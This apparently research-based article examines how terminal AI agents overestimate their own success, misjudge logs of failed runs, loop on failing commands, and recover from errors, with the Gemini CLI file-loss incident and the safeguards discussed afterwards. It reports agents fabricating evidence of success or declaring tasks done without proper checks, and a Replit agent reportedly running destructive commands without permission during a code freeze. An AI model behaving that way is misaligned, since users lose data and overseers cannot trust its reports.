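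The predictions below are the published success rates plus the published gaps between prediction and result.

| Model | TBLite: predicted / actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% / 73% | 77% / 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% / 55% | 56% / 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% / 42% | 63% / 22% |

All three models overestimated their success on both sets of tasks. They lowered their predictions for the harder set, but by slightly less than their results fell. Some optimism is understandable, since the models couldn't look at the environment first and benchmark designers pick tasks that agents find difficult. But the two small models' predictions were much further off than GLM-5.2's, even though all three had the same task descriptions.

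The predictions were also of little use for picking out the tasks a model would fail. Suvarna and colleagues report Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, Tmax about 0.30 and Qwen about 0.40. If a model succeeds a share *s* of the time and gives every task the same forecast *f*, its Brier score is

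$$s(1-s) + (f-s)^2$$

Setting *f* to each model's average prediction gives 0.21, 0.30 and 0.39. The models would have scored about as well by predicting the same number for all 100 tasks. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen both predicted an 88% chance that they would fix an authentication service, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

Like those in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, these forecasts are about a model's own work on a whole task, not about a single command.

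### Judging a finished run

Models also had difficulty recognizing success afterwards. Suvarna and colleagues had each model score the logs of 32 attempts by Qwen at the same task, then took the attempt with the highest score. On TBLite, a random choice would pass 42% of the time and the best possible choice 85%. Qwen's choices passed 54% of the time and GLM-5.2's 65%. The researchers prompted the models not to trust the agent's own claims of success, but the models could only read the logs and couldn't run their own tests.

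In one published example, Qwen predicted an 18% chance of success on a task about registering a machine-learning model. It then solved the task once in 32 attempts, but when it read the logs, it scored 31 of the 32 as successes. Its prediction was 15 percentage points too high, and its estimate from the logs was about 94 points too high. Suvarna and colleagues picked the example, so it may not be typical, but it shows that a model can predict it will probably fail and still score its failed attempts as successes.

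Results in *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) may reflect the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues took 300 runs that had failed their tasks' automatic tests and asked four language models whether the agent had completed the task. By majority vote, the models answered yes for 68% of the runs. The paper concludes that most steps in these runs were sound and that they failed the tests over a few details. But the four models may instead have been accepting failed work. Their close agreement doesn't rule this out, because they could all have missed the same faults. Checking the disputed runs by hand would settle the question.

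The same paper has some evidence on whether agents benefit from training on failed runs. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 12.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on 2,300 runs chosen without regard to outcome, and 10.1% after training on the same number of successful runs. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 18.0% and 15.7%. Each gap is two tasks out of 89. The results also measure how many tasks the models solved, so they are little evidence on whether failed runs improve a model's predictions.

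### How terminal agents get stuck or stop too soon

Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-5 sort failed runs into categories, and a run could fall into more than one. The most common failures for all three models were repeating steps that had already failed to help, disobeying the task's instructions, and verifying their work weakly. The small models did each of these more often than GLM-5.2.

"Weak verification" covers runs in which the agent checked something, but not the thing that mattered, and runs in which it invented evidence of success. A test that covers two of three requirements is counted together with a made-up test result, so the category's size doesn't show how often agents fabricate evidence. Runs in which the agent checked nothing relevant are in a separate category.

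Cheng and colleagues read the failed runs of their 32-billion-parameter model by hand. One task asked the agent to remove warnings about overlong lines in a document, using only synonyms from a given list. The agent put in shorter words that weren't on the list, saw that no warnings remained, and declared the task complete. It had correctly confirmed that the warnings were gone, but hadn't checked that its replacements came from the list.

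In another run, the terminal was waiting for the end of a block of typed text. The agent correctly identified the problem, but it kept sending an end marker followed by the usual interrupt key until time ran out. Elsewhere, the agent's history had grown so long that the system replaced it with a summary. The agent then wrote a "new" program identical to one that had already failed. Cheng and colleagues give no counts for these errors.

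*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for a smaller model. Among the Terminal-Bench tasks it never solved, the model got stuck repeating commands in 30 (39%) and ran out of turns in 20 (26%), with 11 tasks in both groups. After the first error, the number of different commands was 49% of the total issued in successful runs, compared with 18% in failed runs with loops. Kraishan's agents, by contrast, issued the same call three times in a row in under 2% of faulty runs, though they returned to the same tool with changed arguments much more often.

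An agent that repeats a failing command might expect it to work next time, which would be a kind of happy-path bias. It might equally have lost track of what it has tried, or have no other idea, and the logs look the same in all three cases.

### The Gemini CLI incident

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works in a terminal, had destroyed his files. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, he had asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed a reasonable alternative, which was to create a new folder and move the files there.

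The agent then ran `mkdir`, but the command did not create the new folder. The agent continued as if it had, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. Attempts to undo the damage reportedly failed.

On Windows, moving several files to a folder that doesn't exist can destroy all but the last one. If a move command names a destination that isn't an existing folder, Windows can treat it as a new name for the file. Suppose an agent moves `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt` one at a time to a missing folder called `new`. The first move turns `a.txt` into a file called `new`. The second replaces that file with `b.txt`, and the third replaces it again with `c.txt`. Every move can succeed, even though only the contents of `c.txt` remain. This fits the reported outcome but doesn't prove that Gupta's files disappeared this way.

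The failure of `mkdir` is the least certain step. In *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which Gupta published as anuraag2601, the agent told him that the command "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the later moves as successful. It also claimed that the files were now in an unknown location, not that they had been overwritten. A language model's explanation of its own mistake is also generated text, and the word "likely" marks this one as a guess. `mkdir` normally prints an error message when it fails, but the message may never have reached the agent, or the agent may have overlooked it.

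The AI Incident Database lists one report of the case. Its editor's note cites Gupta's post on the project's issue page and a purported record of the whole session. The public evidence therefore comes from one user, although a session record is far better evidence than the agent's apology.

Even a complete record couldn't show what the model predicted. The model may have judged that `mkdir` would work, which is a sensible guess for such a simple command, or it may have made no prediction and just gone on to the next step of its plan. A case like this also can't show how often agents make the mistake, because people write about agents that deleted their files but hardly ever about agents that noticed a failed `mkdir` and tried again.

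The same database note mentions that an agent from the company Replit reportedly ran destructive commands and lost production data during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The note describes the problem as the agent running commands without permission, so the case is weaker evidence about failed steps.

### Which safeguard would have helped, and when

If Gupta's account is right, several ordinary precautions could have saved his files, each at a different moment.

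| Safeguard | When it would have acted | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | Right after `mkdir` | `mkdir` reporting its failure |
| Read back the state | Before the first move | Looking for the new folder |
| Refuse to overwrite files | At the second move | A move command with that setting |
| Transaction | Before the moves became final | A system that can hold back or undo all of them |
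| Snapshot | After the loss | A copy made before the first move |

Stopping at the first error takes the least effort, since joining the commands with `&&` is enough. But it doesn't help if the failure really was silent. Checking whether the folder existed would have worked in either case and taken one command.

The best evidence for reading back the state comes from Mansoor and colleagues. They put a wrapper, a layer of ordinary software, between the agent and its tools. After an ambiguous failure, the wrapper checked whether the action had already taken effect before it allowed a retry. Duplicate actions fell significantly in every setting they tested, and the agents still completed most of their tasks. But the evidence is narrow. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) points out that the experiment covered one model and two tasks, and that the wrapper resolved the ambiguity without telling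 the model. The software did the checking instead of the agent, which may be safer given how little Kraishan's instruction achieved.

Making steps safe to repeat lets an agent run its plan again after an interruption. For example, an agent can use a version of `mkdir` that accepts an existing folder, or attach an idempotency key to a payment. Neither measure detects failures, so neither would have alerted Gemini CLI to the missing folder. Idempotency keys also can't stop an agent from deleting the wrong record or writing bad data for the first time, so they give only partial protection against a third of the harmful recoveries in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*.

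Transactions cover more, but their measured advantage over simpler methods is small so far. *Atomix* tested its transaction system on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, with tool calls failing at random. A simpler method, which returns to a saved checkpoint and replays the steps from there, completed 16 of 30 tasks (53%), and the difference from Atomix was not statistically significant. With only 30 tasks, the simpler method's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%, so the test could easily have missed a useful difference. Atomix helped most when a call had taken effect but failed before it could return an answer. Safe retries were enough for requests that arrived twice.

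### When rollback can't reach the effects

A snapshot of Gupta's folder would probably have reduced the incident to a nuisance, because all the damage was to local files. But restoring a snapshot can't reverse a payment or unsend an email. After a payment, it only removes the agent's own record of the charge, so the agent may charge the customer again.

These cases need a compensating action, such as a refund, and that action can fail too. For example, a charge might time out, and the refund the agent requests to be safe might time out as well. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) discusses this difficulty.

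| | Refund took effect | Refund didn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge took effect** | Customer is back where they started | Customer has paid |
| **Charge didn't** | Shop has given money away, if the system allows it | Nothing has happened |

When an agent can't tell whether each of two requests succeeded or failed, there are four possible outcomes. Sending both requests again could make matters worse by repeating one that already succeeded, while stopping might leave the customer without an order. An idempotency key helps only for as long as the server stores it, and the rules differ between services. Asking a person is often the right choice, but they may not answer before the deadline.

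If the agent had looked up the charge before requesting the refund, there would have been only two possibilities, or one if the payment service keeps reliable records. If no lookup is available, the agent has to check before it sends the charge, while the shop can still cancel the order at no cost.
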